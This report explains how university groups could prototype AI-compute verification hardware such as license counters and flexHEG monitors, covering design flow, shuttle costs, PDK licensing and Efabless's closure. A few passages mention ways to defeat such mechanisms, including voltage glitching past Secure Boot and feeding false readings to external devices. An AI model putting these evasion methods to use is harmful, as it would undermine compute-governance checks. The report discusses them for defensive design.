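# Academic Access to Chip Fabrication and the Limits of FPGA Prototypes for AI Verification Hardware

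## How a chip is made and where verification hardware would sit

Verification hardware is equipment that gives evidence of whether someone is following a rule or agreement about AI. Most proposals start from the AI accelerator, a chip built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models, such as one of Nvidia's data-center GPUs. Training a frontier model can take more than 100,000 of these chips, and a few companies dominate their design and manufacture. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025) therefore describes the hardware as a promising place to check what developers do. A governance feature is a hardware function that measures, reports or restricts the use of an accelerator.

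Most verification hardware for AI chips has been proposed but not built. A university group can test a design in two main ways. It can load the circuit into a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose logic users can reconfigure after manufacture, or it can have a factory make a small test chip, usually with a much older manufacturing process than the one used for current accelerators. How well either represents the hardware in a production accelerator depends on how a circuit description becomes a physical chip and on where the verification hardware would sit.

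### One small circuit, from code to silicon

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes placing thousands of small "security blocks" throughout each accelerator. Each block stores a usage allowance that starts at zero when the chip powers on, rises when the block receives a valid license from an authorizer, and falls by one with each operation. When the allowance is zero, the block halts logic that is essential to the chip.

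Designers write such behavior down as register-transfer level code, or RTL, which describes what each stored number becomes at the next tick of the chip's clock. In Verilog, a common language for the purpose, the allowance comes to about four lines (the sign `<=` loads a new value at the next tick):

```
if (reset)                             allowance <= 0;
else if (license_valid)                allowance <= allowance + grant;
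else if (operation && allowance != 0)  allowance <= allowance - 1;
assign enable = (allowance != 0);
```

The rest of the block consists mainly of a random-number generator and a circuit that checks the digital signature on each license. The signature checker makes up most of the block. Petrie estimates that it needs roughly 9,000 logic gates, and that the whole block needs under 40,000 transistors. A group could write its own checker or license one as a finished circuit block, which engineers call IP (intellectual property). Many licensed blocks enter a design at this stage, as RTL.

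Engineers test the code before anyone pays to have the chip made. They simulate it with invented inputs and attach assertions, which are statements that must hold at every tick. They also use model checking, which searches the circuit's reachable states for one that breaks a rule. The four lines above contain a mistake that these methods can catch. If a license arrives on the same tick as an operation, the second line takes effect but the third does not, so the operation uses no units. The assertion "every operation uses one unit" fails in simulation only if the inputs happen to include this coincidence, but a model checker can find it without relying on chance.

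Engineers call this work verification, or design verification in full. In arms control, "verification" means establishing that a party keeps to an agreement. A counter can pass every test of its RTL and still be worthless as treaty evidence because its owner has found a way around it. Design verification is also never quite finished. According to *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (2026), it still depends on labor-intensive methods, and vulnerabilities from before fabrication can remain unnoticed when the chip is deployed.

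Designers can also load the RTL onto an FPGA at this point. *Bringing Chip Tapeout Into University Education* (Pezzarossa, Schoeberl et al., 2026) describes a program at five European universities that uses FPGAs to check whether a design boots, runs its software and works with physical peripherals. A design can fail these checks even if each of its parts has passed simulation.

Synthesis is the first design step that depends on the factory. A program translates the RTL into gates from a library of predesigned cells. A 32-bit allowance becomes 32 flip-flops, cells that hold one bit each, and perhaps a few hundred gates to add, subtract and compare with zero. The cell library is part of the process design kit, or PDK, the files and rules a designer needs to lay out a chip for one factory process. Synthesizing the same RTL with a different PDK produces a circuit with different area, speed and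 power consumption.

The next step is layout, in which engineers use software to decide where each cell goes and how the wires run. They rework the result until every signal arrives in time for the next tick. Memories and input/output cells usually come from the PDK or a licensor as finished drawings for the chosen process. Layout matters more to a governance feature than to most circuits. The RTL does not specify how far apart components sit, and Petrie wants the security transistors directly beside the logic they control, so that anyone who edits the chip with an ion beam risks breaking it.

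The design goes through a last round of checks before manufacture. Design-rule checking compares the drawn shapes with the factory's limits, such as the minimum gap between two wires. Layout-versus-schematic checking confirms that the shapes form the intended circuit, and equivalence checking confirms that the circuit still does what the RTL describes. The designers then hand the finished layout to the factory, a step called tapeout. Nvidia, for example, designs its chips and leaves their manufacture to a contract manufacturer, or foundry.

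Mask makers turn the layout into a set of photomasks, using an electron beam to draw each pattern onto a plate of very pure quartz (Samsung, *A short introduction to semiconductor fabrication*). Light shines through the mask, optics shrink the image onto a light-sensitive coating on a silicon wafer, and the machine moves the wafer slightly and prints the next copy. Etching removes the material that the coating no longer covers. Doping adds impurities that give the silicon its electrical behavior. According to *How are microchips made?* from the Belgian research center imec, the factory repeats these steps hundreds of times, first for the transistors and then for the metal that connects them. A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, according to *How microchips are made* from ASML, the Dutch maker of lithography machines. A set of masks works for only one layout, so customers who need a handful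 of chips often share masks and wafers on a multi-project wafer shuttle.

The factory tests the wafer, cuts it into single chips and seals each in a package with external connections. The designers can then begin bring-up, starting with power, clock and reset, followed by the debugging port and then software. Pezzarossa and colleagues advise planning the circuit board, test firmware and packaging before the tapeout. Their chip uses low-voltage signals, so the test board needs extra parts to connect it to ordinary 3.3-volt peripherals.

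Besides the cost of fabrication, universities face restrictions on design software and PDKs. Designers need the software at every step from simulation to the final checks, and commercial versions have restrictive licenses. Many PDKs require confidentiality agreements, and export controls can exclude some students altogether. *Croc* (Zelioli, Sauter et al., 2026) describes a course at ETH Zurich that avoids these restrictions. Students use the free programs Verilator for simulation, Yosys for synthesis and OpenROAD for layout, with an open 130 nm PDK, which anyone may use and publish without a confidentiality agreement. In spring 2025, 65 students completed 33 designs. Thirty of these became manufacturable layouts, and the funding covered fabrication of five. A first demonstrator on the same platform ran at 82 MHz in the laboratory, about the speed of a simple microcontroller.

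### What a node is

The "130 nm" in that example names a node, a generation of manufacturing process. Until the mid-1990s, the number gave both the length of a transistor's gate (the part that switches the current) and half the spacing between wires, which were about the same. Each generation shrank both by about 30 percent, which halved the area of a circuit, since 0.7 × 0.7 is roughly 0.5.

Then chipmakers began to shrink gates faster than wires. Transistors at the 130 nm node had 70 nm gates, according to Moore's 2020 article *The Node Is Nonsense*. At its 22 nm node, in 2011, Intel introduced the FinFET, a transistor whose channel is a thin fin rising from the silicon, with the gate wrapped around it. None of the node's main dimensions was 22 nm, since the gates were 26 nm long, the half-spacing of the wires was 40 nm and the fins were 8 nm wide. Node names aren't comparable between companies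 either. Intel's "10 nm" is closer in density to the "7 nm" of TSMC and Samsung, as All About Industries' *The 2-Nanometer Process and the Performance Trap* notes.

Within one company, node names still put processes in order. In this report, a mature node is a process of 28 nm or older, and an advanced node is a FinFET or later process of 16 nm or newer. GlobalFoundries' 22 nm process, which Pezzarossa and colleagues used for their first joint chip, falls between the two. "Leading-edge" means the newest process in volume production. In its 2 nm process, TSMC has replaced the fin with thin sheets of silicon that the gate surrounds on all sides. A student's 130 nm transistor therefore differs from the newest ones in construction as well as size.

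### What the hardware would measure or restrict

Five kinds of governance feature recur in the proposals.

- Usage metering counts some measure of work, such as clock cycles or arithmetic operations. The chip signs the count with a key of its own, so that an outsider can tell where the figure came from.
- Licensing gives the count a consequence. The chip stops or slows down once it has done the amount of work that its current license allows.
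- Workload attestation provides signed evidence about what the chip ran, for example that a developer carried out a certain safety test or left a certain dataset out of training.
- Location checks time a chip's reply to a challenge from a server at a known place. No signal outruns light, so a reply within one millisecond puts the chip less than 150 kilometers away.
- Limits on links between chips keep an owner from joining accelerators into a cluster big enough for frontier training. One version allows fast connections only inside a fixed group of chips.

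These ideas are at very different stages. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) graded 20 mechanisms and rated software-based location checks as near-term. It rated on-chip metering and hardware-enforced licensing as "require R&D", meaning they are technically plausible but lack working prototypes. It rated link limits built into the chips lower still, as speculative. A working university prototype of an on-chip meter would therefore be a real advance, provided people understood what it did and did not demonstrate.

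### The flexHEG proposal

Unlike a license counter, which does one job, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG) would surround accelerators with a programmable monitor that could check whatever rules the parties agree on. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) set out the idea in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, a study for ARIA, a British public agency that funds research. One of their examples is a statement that the number of operations a developer used to train a model was below a certain limit, without giving the exact number.

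The guarantee processor, which does the monitoring, would be a small general-purpose processor with a published design, so that rival governments could inspect it without access to the accelerator maker's trade secrets. A secure enclosure surrounds both it and the accelerator. A tamper-evident enclosure shows that someone has opened it, which may be enough where inspectors visit. A tamper-responsive enclosure uses sensors to detect a breach, then erases secret keys or permanently disables the chip. Both types must also let heat escape, up to 1,200 watts per chip for Nvidia's B200.

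For stronger guarantees, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) adds an interlock, a component through which all data entering or leaving the accelerator must pass. The guarantee processor then has direct access to the traffic and depends much less on the accelerator's own reports. The difficulty is that the interlock must keep up with the traffic. By the paper's figures, Nvidia's H100 exchanges about 3 terabytes a second with its memory, 900 gigabytes a second over its direct links to other GPUs, and 128 gigabytes a second over the bus that leads to the wider network. An interlock on the memory path would have to handle about 3 terabytes a second. One in the network card would have to handle only 128 gigabytes a second, but traffic on the direct links would bypass it.

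### On the die, in firmware, or outside

The usage allowance could sit in any of three places. One is on the accelerator's own die, as Petrie's security block. This places it close to the data and makes it hard to reach. But only the accelerator's designer can add it, the change takes years, and it can't be added to chips already in use.

The allowance can be implemented in firmware, the low-level code that runs on a chip's built-in processors, so it needs no new silicon. In Petrie's earlier design, from *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024), the chip counts clock cycles and halts when a signed license runs out. Many chips have a safeguard called Secure Boot and run only firmware that the manufacturer has signed, so an outside group would need the manufacturer's help to install the allowance on them. Petrie and Aarne explain that an attacker can sometimes get unsigned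 firmware past Secure Boot by disturbing the supply voltage during the signature check.

The third place is an external device on the accelerator's board, bus or network. For example, a flexHEG guarantee processor could be a replacement network card, and one existing prototype uses measurements of the accelerator's power consumption. Outsiders can develop such a device without redesigning the accelerator. But an owner can also disconnect it or feed it false readings more easily, which is why Petrie and Aarne pair it with an enclosure. A chiplet, a separate piece of silicon inside the accelerator's package, is a middle case because another company could make it, but it has to go in before the package is closed.

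What a prototype can show depends on where the verification hardware sits. If it is an external device, an FPGA prototype may be close to the final product. A firmware change requires no fabrication, but it has to be tested on the real accelerator. A prototype of an on-die counter, whether on an FPGA or a test chip, omits the rest of the accelerator and so cannot reveal flaws there. For example, if the finished accelerator has a path for computation that no security block guards, an attacker can use it without tampering with any counter. To address this, Petrie proposes auditing the accelerator's complete layout, which a prototype of the counter cannot replace.

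The attacker may also be the chip's own user. O'Gara and colleagues stress that this is unusual, since most chip security protects users' secrets from other people. If a university group demonstrates its usage counter on an FPGA, it has good evidence that the RTL counts correctly. A government about to rely on the counter would also want to know whether 10,000 copies fit in less than 1 percent of the accelerator's area, as Petrie estimates, whether they slow the chip down, and whether a well-funded laboratory could disable them. Which of these claims can anyone support without making a leading-edge accelerator?

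## How multi-project wafer shuttles divide the cost of fabrication

A European university group can have a small circuit, such as a usage counter, made in silicon for a fabrication fee of about €3,000 to €4,000 if it uses a mature node and shares masks with other customers. The cost of masks is the main obstacle for anyone who wants only a few chips. Each layer needs its own mask, and the set costs the same whether the factory prints one wafer with it or ten thousand. A company that sells millions of chips can spread this cost across them, but a research group that didn't share masks would have to pay for the whole set to get 40 chips.

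On a multi-project wafer (MPW) shuttle, many customers' designs sit side by side on one set of masks. The lithography machine prints them all in a single field, for example 20 by 20 mm, so each field contains one copy of every design. A wafer 200 mm across holds about 50 complete fields, so even one wafer can supply each customer with several dozen chips.

### What a project pays

In the simplest model, each project pays for masks and wafers in proportion to its area, and pays for its own packaging and testing:

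```
fee  = (masks + wafers) × max(own area, minimum area) / total area sold
bill = fee + packaging + testing
```

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the masks cost €160,000, the wafers cost €40,000 and the customers together buy 200 mm². Each square millimeter then costs €1,000. If the run has a 10 mm² minimum, a group with a 3 mm² design pays €10,000. Packaging and testing add €5,000, for a total of €15,000. The same chips would cost €205,000 if the group paid for a whole run itself.

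Real prices are similar. Europractice, a broker with European Union funding, lists a 180 nm process from the foundry X-FAB at €1,260 per mm² in 2026. The minimum area is 10 mm², so the smallest fee is €12,600, which includes 50 chips. Optional features, such as transistors for higher voltages, can raise it to €16,200. In the invented example, the group's fee is 5 percent of the cost of masks and wafers. Europractice puts the usual share at 5 to 10 percent of a dedicated run at best, and TSMC's *CyberShuttle*, a page on the foundry's shuttle service, lists savings of up to 90 percent.

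Empty space raises the price per square millimeter needed to cover the run. If customers bought only 100 mm² in the example, that price would be €2,000. Brokers mostly publish fixed prices, so they need enough bookings to break even. UMS, which makes gallium-based chips, may postpone a run when customers book too little area. The German research foundry IHP ties the price of its open-source shuttles to the total area, charging €1,500 per mm² once it passes 100 mm² and €1,000 once it passes 150 mm². At either threshold, the customers together pay €150,000.

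For a small governance feature, the minimum area matters more than the price per square millimeter. Petrie's security block, with fewer than 40,000 transistors, would take up well under 1 mm² at 180 nm, so on the X-FAB run its designers would pay mostly for silicon they didn't need. They could fill the space with variants of the block or with other students' designs, but X-FAB charges an extra €1,000 for verification if one submission contains four or more independent designs.

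In 2003, Europractice introduced a cheaper option called mini@sic, in which it buys a standard block on a foundry's shuttle and resells it in smaller pieces. At the Taiwanese foundry UMC, a full 180 nm block of 25 mm² costs €15,920, and a ninth of the block costs €3,430. The smaller piece costs about twice as much per square millimeter, but it saves a group with a tiny design over €12,000.

The table gives Europractice's discounted mini@sic prices for 2026. The last column is a calculation from the listed rates.

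| Process | Minimum area charged | Minimum fee | Fee for a 4 mm² design |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| UMC 180 nm | 2.3 mm² | €3,430 | €6,860 (two pieces) |
| IHP 130 nm | 0.8 mm² | €2,880 | €14,400 |
| TSMC 65 nm | 1 mm² | €3,691 | €14,491 |
| TSMC 28 nm | 1 mm² | €8,509 | €33,529 |

Customers without the discount pay more, for example €4,491 for the smallest 65 nm design. A square millimeter at 28 nm holds several times as many gates as one at 65 nm, so a large processor may be cheaper per gate at the newer node. A usage counter fits within the minimum area at all four nodes, so the extra density would not make it cheaper. Its designers would choose 28 nm for transistors closer to those of a real accelerator, and would pay more than twice the 65 nm fee. Prices at 16 nm and below are higher still.

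Groups can also divide a slot among themselves. Pezzarossa and colleagues report that 20 students in six teams at the Technical University of Denmark shared a 10 mm² design at 130 nm, and that the slot cost about €15,000. That is about €750 per student.

### From reservation to delivery

A shuttle leaves on a fixed date, and the preparations start months earlier. These were the dates for three 65 nm runs in Europractice's *TSMC Run Schedule 2026* (2026) for mini@sic customers:

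| Run | Reserve by | Sign quote by | Trial layout | Final layout | Tapeout | Estimated shipment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July | Mar 25 | May 22 | Jun 9 | Jul 7 | Jul 21 | Oct 2 |
| September | May 25 | Jul 17 | Aug 4 | Sep 1 | Sep 15 | Nov 27 |
| November | Jul 25 | Sep 18 | Oct 6 | Nov 3 | Nov 17 | Jan 29, 2027 |

A group on the July run reserved a place more than three months before its final layout was due. Early booking matters because several TSMC shuttles are heavily loaded, and Europractice keeps a waiting list if necessary. The group then had until May 22 to commit to the purchase by signing the quote.

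The export-control check happens at this early stage. The customer fills in a form that the broker uses to determine whether it can legally supply this technology to this user. The timing varies by foundry. IHP asks for the export information on the day of registration and the finished layout 14 days later. Customers use Europractice's *Prototyping & Fabrication Services* portal to choose runs, request quotes and handle export compliance. Those served by imec can also download design kits and track the status of their confidentiality agreements there.

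The trial layout lets the foundry find problems while the group still has time to fix them. *Tapeout*, a designer's guide to submitting chips through the American broker Muse Semiconductor, describes the requirements. The trial has to contain every layer the final layout will use. The designer runs the latest version of every TSMC design-rule check and uploads a summary of each. The export and shipping forms are also due before the trial.

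For the July run, the final layout was due on July 7. Groups that use certain licensed circuit blocks need to finish two weeks earlier. For instance, a vendor may keep the drawing of a memory block secret and give the university only its outline and connections. The vendor then sends the real drawing to TSMC, whose staff merge it into the university's layout. The staff can ask for a new submission over a typo or a missing file, and a group can lose its place because of an error at this stage.

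The foundry next combines the customers' designs into one field and makes the masks. After tapeout on July 21, nobody could change the designs. Fabrication and shipping took an estimated 73 days. Extra steps take longer; for example, grinding the wafers thinner than usual adds up to 12 days. Finally, the foundry saws the wafers into individual chips, a step called dicing.

The chips arrive bare and untested unless the customer orders packaging. IHP delivers 40 by default and X-FAB 50, with further chips at €25 each when available. Europractice's foundries usually deliver 20 to 50. That is enough to check whether a counter works and to roughly estimate how much its speed varies from chip to chip. It is too few to measure a rare manufacturing defect, and a group that studies tampering will destroy some of its samples.

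### What a missed deadline or a design error costs

Suppose a doctoral student's layout was not ready on July 7. The September run was only eight weeks later, but its reservation deadline had passed on May 25, and Europractice does not accept backup reservations. Unless Europractice still had room on the September run, the student would have to wait for the November run. The chips would then arrive on January 29 instead of October 2, a delay of 17 weeks.

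Older nodes can have even fewer runs because fewer customers want them. In 2026 Europractice merged its TSMC 130 nm runs into a single shuttle, and its *TSMC Run Schedule 2026* for full-size designs also lists only one run at 90 nm. Missing a deadline at these nodes can delay a chip by a year. Providers can also cancel runs, as Europractice did with a 65 nm run in January 2026. Guthaus, Batten and colleagues (2023), in *NSF Integrated Circuit Research, Education and Workforce Development Workshop Final Report*, warn that overbooked and canceled shuttles can significantly affect when students graduate.

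Europractice also charges a cancellation fee on GlobalFoundries runs if the customer withdraws more than two weeks after the registration deadline or fails to deliver a layout that passes the design-rule checks in time.

A design error sets a group back more than a missed deadline does, because the group discovers it only after the chips come back. The broker's checks establish only that the factory can make the shapes in the design, so a usage counter that miscounts when a license arrives on the same tick as an operation would pass them all. If the student received chips on October 2, took a month to find the fault and then booked a new run with the same lead time, the corrected chips would arrive in May, and the group would have to pay the fabrication fee again. The two rounds would take almost 14 months from first reservation to second delivery, in a doctorate that may last three or four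 years.

The time from design to packaged chip already exceeds the length of typical courses, theses and research projects, according to *Improving Chip Design Enablement for Universities in Europe* (Krupp, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025). Research grants also often don't cover shuttle fees.

Designers can limit the damage by planning for failure. The shared chip that Pezzarossa and colleagues describe has a separate reset and clock control for each student circuit, so a fault in one does not prevent testing of the others. The organizers also keep backup designs for circuits that miss the deadline. A group testing several versions of a security block could do the same and still get results if one version failed.

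A multi-level mask run, which Europractice offers at IHP and X-FAB, also lets a customer choose the date instead of following the shuttle timetable. Each mask holds four layers of one customer's chip, so the customer needs a quarter as many masks. The customer pays for the whole run and receives a few hundred chips.

### Who runs the shuttles

Shared fabrication for universities grew out of a chip-design course that Lynn Conway taught at MIT in 1978. Danny Cohen then founded MOSIS at the University of Southern California with money from DARPA, the US military's research agency. A trial run in August 1980 combined 65 projects from eight organizations, and regular service began in January 1981. Designers got their chips back about a month after a run closed, which is much faster than today's more complex processes allow. By the end of 1989, MOSIS had handled more than 12,000 projects.

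Until 2020, MOSIS also made chips for university classes free of charge, first with support from the US National Science Foundation and later out of its commercial profits. When Guthaus and colleagues surveyed the brokers in 2023, MOSIS was a paid service offering processes from 350 nm to 12 nm. They recommended that the government restart a free program for students.

Europractice, a consortium of five research organizations including imec and Germany's Fraunhofer IIS, has served Europe since 1995. More than 600 universities and research institutes use it, and small companies can also buy fabrication through it. In 2024 it received 837 designs from 42 countries. European universities and institutes submitted 69 percent of them, and 52 designs came from the United States. A third of the designs used nodes from 350 nm to 110 nm. Only 28 used FinFET processes, so a university test chip at an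 advanced node is still unusual. Its current EU funding, for a project called Europractice 2.0, runs until September 2028.

Researchers can also lose access through a broker for non-technical reasons. Europractice's French partner CMP had to stop its runs at three suppliers, including STMicroelectronics, for what Europractice calls administrative reasons. A new organization, CIME-P, took over in October 2022. The interruption contributed to the first drop in Europractice's annual number of designs in a decade.

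CMC Microsystems plays a similar role for Canadian institutions and also offers processes for optical chips and tiny mechanical devices. Muse Semiconductor, founded in 2018, concentrates on TSMC. It first worked only with university researchers but now also accepts companies. According to the 2023 survey, it sold shared space at 180, 65, 40 and 28 nm, with a minimum area of 5 mm² at 180 nm and 1 mm² at the smaller nodes.

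TSMC has run its own shuttle service, CyberShuttle, since 1998. It covers processes from 500 nm to 2 nm and runs up to ten shuttles a month. The service is meant for TSMC's customers, and companies use it to test circuit blocks before paying for a full mask set. Most universities reach TSMC's shuttles through a broker, which handles the paperwork and answers technical questions that a foundry has little reason to answer for someone buying 1 mm².

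### What the licenses and confidentiality terms allow

Europractice negotiates low prices for commercial design software, but universities may use these licenses only for teaching and non-commercial research. A university spinoff can build a proof-of-concept chip with certain tools at low cost, but it pays a further fee if it wants to sell the result.

Getting the PDK can take longer than buying the software. Guthaus and colleagues explain that many foundries hand it over only after the customer has committed to a tapeout. So a group has to choose and fund a process before it can find out whether its circuit will work well in it. Some foundries also make a designer wait a year before switching from their technology to a competitor's comparable one. According to Krupp and colleagues, some PDKs have to stay on isolated computers in secure rooms, and a small group may have nobody to set these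 up.

Export controls can exclude a student because of nationality, visa or current location. Some American instructors have therefore had to run two versions of the same class, one with a commercial PDK and one with an open PDK that no factory can manufacture from. An international project on AI verification is likely to run into this problem early, since it would want engineers from rival countries to work on the same design.

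The terms also limit what a university may publish:

- The PDK's transistor models, design rules and cell libraries are confidential, so a group cannot release them along with its results.
- Most academic software licenses forbid benchmark comparisons between tools.
- Scripts that control commercial tools are risky to share. Software companies have threatened to revoke the licenses of universities that tried to pass on modified versions.

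Universities can usually publish RTL they wrote themselves. Pezzarossa and colleagues open-sourced the code for their shared chip, although they made the first version of the chip with commercial software and GlobalFoundries' 22 nm process. Other researchers can simulate that code, load it onto an FPGA or synthesize it for a different factory, but they need their own access to the PDK to reproduce the 22 nm layout.

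This is a particular problem for flexHEG's guarantee processor, which depends on open inspection. If a university builds one with a confidential PDK, a foreign inspector can read the RTL to check the logic, but would also need the layout and cell library to check that the manufactured chip matches it. The university has no right to share those, and export controls may prevent the foundry from doing so.

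## Open process design kits and the closure of Efabless

An open PDK removes this legal obstacle. A university that builds a guarantee processor with one can publish the code, the cell library and the finished layout, and a foreign inspector can download all of them without signing anything. The best-known open PDKs are for processes that SkyWater runs in the United States, GlobalFoundries in Singapore and IHP in Germany. All three processes are 130 nm or older.

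For more than four years, small customers mostly got access to SkyWater's process through one company, Efabless. Efabless shut down in early 2025 with about 500 customer designs in production. Its successors now handle more small designs than it did, but they depend on the same few foundries and some of the same people.

### What an open PDK contains and permits

IHP's kit has 84 standard cells for digital circuits, input/output cells in several strengths, and finished layouts for memory blocks of up to 16 kilobytes (Yazici, 2025, *IHP OpenPDK Roadmap*). It also includes simulation models, raw measurement data, and layout rules that free programs can read (Grabinski, 2025, *Low Cost Open Source MPW Access with IHP 130nm BiCMOS OpenPDK*).

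With an open PDK, a group may publish its full layout, down to the transistors inside each cell, but it doesn't have to. One of the new brokers, wafer.space, accepts closed designs on an open process. On IHP's open-source runs, a European university pays €2,880 per mm² for a closed design in the basic 130 nm process and at most €1,500 for an open one, according to Europractice.

Other people can also reproduce the design. HeiChips, a chip with 14 projects from a 2025 summer school, uses IHP's open PDK and free design software. One of its designers, mole99, writes in *And another chip submitted for tapeout* that one command generates the complete layout. An inspector could run such a command on the published RTL and check whether the result matches the file sent to the foundry.

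The inspector could then compare the file with a manufactured chip. A laboratory would strip the chip one layer at a time, photograph each layer and align the pictures with the published layout. Texplained, a company that does such imaging and reverse engineering, worked with the chip-sharing service Tiny Tapeout in 2025, according to Tiny Tapeout's *2025 Year in Review*. The procedure destroys the chip, so an inspector would have to pick samples at random and assume the rest are the same. Pictures of the wiring would also not show a change made only to the doping.

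Open kits can be less complete than commercial ones. In mid-2025, IHP's free rule checker covered 85 percent of the layout rules, so a design could pass it and still break one of the remaining rules. Chinese and American engineers can both download IHP's PDK, but export rules still apply to the chips themselves.

### Three open processes

SkyWater's SKY130 began as a process of the chipmaker Cypress. Tampere University's 2026 lecture slides, *Skywater*, describe it as a hybrid of 180 nm and 130 nm technology that suits small microcontrollers. GlobalFoundries' GF180MCU is a 180 nm process. IHP's SG13G2 is a 130 nm process that adds very fast bipolar transistors for radio circuits. A cheaper version, SG13CMOS, omits these transistors, which a digital governance feature would not need.

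| Process | Node | Approximate logic density | Memory and missing blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SKY130 | 180/130 nm hybrid | 60,000 cells per mm² | Memory is bulky; permanent storage was still in development in 2024 |
| GF180MCU | 180 nm | 30,000 cells per mm² | Memory is bulky; users are adding memory blocks of their own |
| SG13G2 | 130 nm | Tens of thousands of cells per mm² | Up to 16 kilobytes per memory block; permanent storage was still in development in 2025 |

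The densities in the table are rough estimates based on the size of a Tiny Tapeout tile, the smallest area the service sells. IEEE UofT ASIC Team's *SimProc* (2025), which describes a University of Toronto student processor, reports that four SKY130 tiles measure about 320 by 200 micrometers, so one tile is about 0.016 mm². Tiny Tapeout's *Wafer.space* reports that GF180MCU has about half the density of SKY130 and that each of its larger tiles has a target of 1,000 cells. The estimates assume that a SKY130 tile also holds about 1,000 cells.

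Petrie's security block has fewer than 40,000 transistors, equivalent to at most 10,000 simple gates. It would occupy roughly 0.17 mm² in SKY130 and 0.33 mm² in GF180MCU.

Memory is a tighter limit than logic. The Toronto students had to cut their processor's memory from 256 bytes to 64 to fit the design into four tiles. A license counter needs only a few bytes, but a guarantee processor that runs general software would need many memory blocks or a separate memory chip. KianV, a GF180MCU design that can run Linux, has a controller for external memory.

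The most important gap for governance features is permanent storage, because a usage meter's secret signing key has to survive when the power goes off. Commercial chips usually keep such keys in fuses or other memory that the maker can write only once. SkyWater's factory can make non-volatile memory, but in 2024 Efabless still listed write-once memory and flash as future products for its customers, in slides for Open Source EDA Birds of a Feather, a session on free design tools. In 2025, IHP was developing write-once memory for its open PDK in a publicly funded project.

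Until such blocks are available, a university could put the key in a separate memory chip, but an owner could more easily read or replace it there. Petrie's license counter mostly avoids the problem because its allowance resets to zero at power-on. It has to store only the authorizer's public key, which designers can wire into the logic.

All three processes are also slow by the standards of an accelerator. Efabless's slides list 50 megabits a second for the pins on one of the company's chip templates. A flexHEG interlock in a network card would have to handle about 20,000 times that rate. A test chip made in one of these processes could check the interlock's logic, but only with traffic slowed to the chip's speed.

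### From free shuttles to Tiny Tapeout

Open PDKs became useful to people outside the chip industry when Google began paying to fabricate open-source designs, at no cost to the designers. Efabless managed the runs, and SkyWater made the chips.

Efabless supplied a ready-made chip frame called Caravel, which contained the pins and a small section for testing and control. Designers put their own circuits in the empty area in the middle. Because the manufacturing process was untried, Caravel's engineers built one memory from dedicated memory cells and another from ordinary flip-flops, so that the chip could still work if one failed.

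Designers submitted 45 projects to the first call, which closed on November 30, 2020, and the organizers selected 40. First-time designers made 60 percent of them, according to FOSSi Foundation's *45 chips in 30 days* (2021).

Efabless opened a paid service, chipIgnite, in 2021. At the launch, it announced a price of $9,750 for 10 mm² in SKY130, 100 packaged chips and five test boards. Customers could keep their designs private and were guaranteed a place, whereas applicants for the free runs had to be selected. Efabless planned the first run around university courses, including one at Stanford. Designs were due on June 18, 2021, and the company planned to deliver in early October.

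A 10 mm² slot is far more than most students need. On the second free run, one team had already combined up to 16 designs in a single slot, according to the run's public list at FOSS EDA Tools. Tiny Tapeout, founded by the engineer Matt Venn, turned the same idea into a service. It divides a slot into tiles and connects them all to a switching circuit. The chip's user selects one design at a time, and that design can then use eight input pins, eight output pins and eight bidirectional pins. Every customer gets the same chip, with everyone's designs on it.

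Tiny Tapeout tried this on a free run in September 2022 with 152 designs, then moved to chipIgnite. Halfacree reports in *Open Source Silicon Project Tiny Tapeout Hits Trouble* that prices fell to as little as $100 a design. On a subsidized run in 2025, a tile cost €50, a circuit board with the chip €100 and shipping €25. Petrie's security block would need about ten tiles, so a student could have had it made and delivered for about €625 at those prices. IHP's smallest mini@sic slot costs more than four times as much, without packaging or a board.

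### How Efabless closed

Less than a month before the closure, Efabless published a post about its "bright future". The company reported that 50 academic institutions used its services and that customers had taped out 80 commercial designs since it began. It also reported 13,000 community members and over 1,400 designs, although many of these never became chips. In another statement, which EE Journal carried, Efabless put the number of tapeouts at 600. These are the company's own figures, and an institution that "used" Efabless could have made one student project or a series of research chips.

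In early March 2025, Efabless announced that it had shut down "until further notice" because of "funding challenges". On April 7 it transferred all its assets to a separate company, which would sell them and pay Efabless' creditors, according to *Express interest*, Efabless' notice to potential buyers. California law allows this procedure as an alternative to bankruptcy.

Efabless gave no fuller explanation in either notice. Tiny Tapeout (2025) wrote in a customer FAQ that a funding round Efabless had expected to close fell through unexpectedly. Halfacree, citing unnamed sources, reported that a grant the company was counting on had not arrived. The two accounts may refer to the same money. Tiny Tapeout worked closely with Efabless, so its account carries more weight, but it too is secondhand.

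We can only infer why Efabless ran out of money so quickly. Eighty commercial designs at the launch price of $9,750 would have brought in about $780,000 over the company's whole life, before it paid SkyWater. Actual revenue was higher, because universities and other customers also paid and prices changed. But Efabless raised $6.3 million in October 2023 alone, from investors including GlobalFoundries and the design-software company Synopsys (Efabless, 2023). It probably depended more on investors than on customers, and if so, a failed funding round would have been enough to close it.

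Tiny Tapeout also estimated that, without Efabless, it would need about 50 times its volume to get the same price. This may be because Efabless was selling below cost, or because it got better terms by pooling many customers' orders.

### What happened to the unfinished chips

Tiny Tapeout had three runs under way. The chips from its eighth run, TT08, were finished but unpackaged, and those from TT09 were still in SkyWater's factory. TT10 was open for submissions. The organizers wrote in *Efabless shuts down* that they did not know whether they would receive the TT08 or TT09 chips, and promised refunds if they couldn't ship them.

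ChipFoundry, a new company started by former Efabless staff, acquired the chips containing the 135 TT08 designs and had them packaged. By late September 2025, Tiny Tapeout had received 100 bare chips and 100 packaged ones, fewer than one packaged chip per design, but each chip contains all 135 designs. Tiny Tapeout shipped them on December 1, almost 15 months after submissions closed. The original plan was to send out boards from May, according to Tom's Hardware's *Efabless shuts down, fate of Tiny Tapeout chip production projects unclear*.

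The 369 TT09 designs fared worse. Tiny Tapeout wrote that SkyWater was unlikely to finish the wafers, and as of December 2026, Tiny Tapeout still gives no delivery date. It also canceled TT10.

Tiny Tapeout moved most of the digital designs from all three runs to a run on IHP's process that closed on March 28, 2025, within weeks of the shutdown. It had already completed two experimental chips there, which helps explain the speed. It could move only designs written as code, because the tools could synthesize those again for IHP's cells. Analog circuits and hand-drawn layouts would have needed a redesign.

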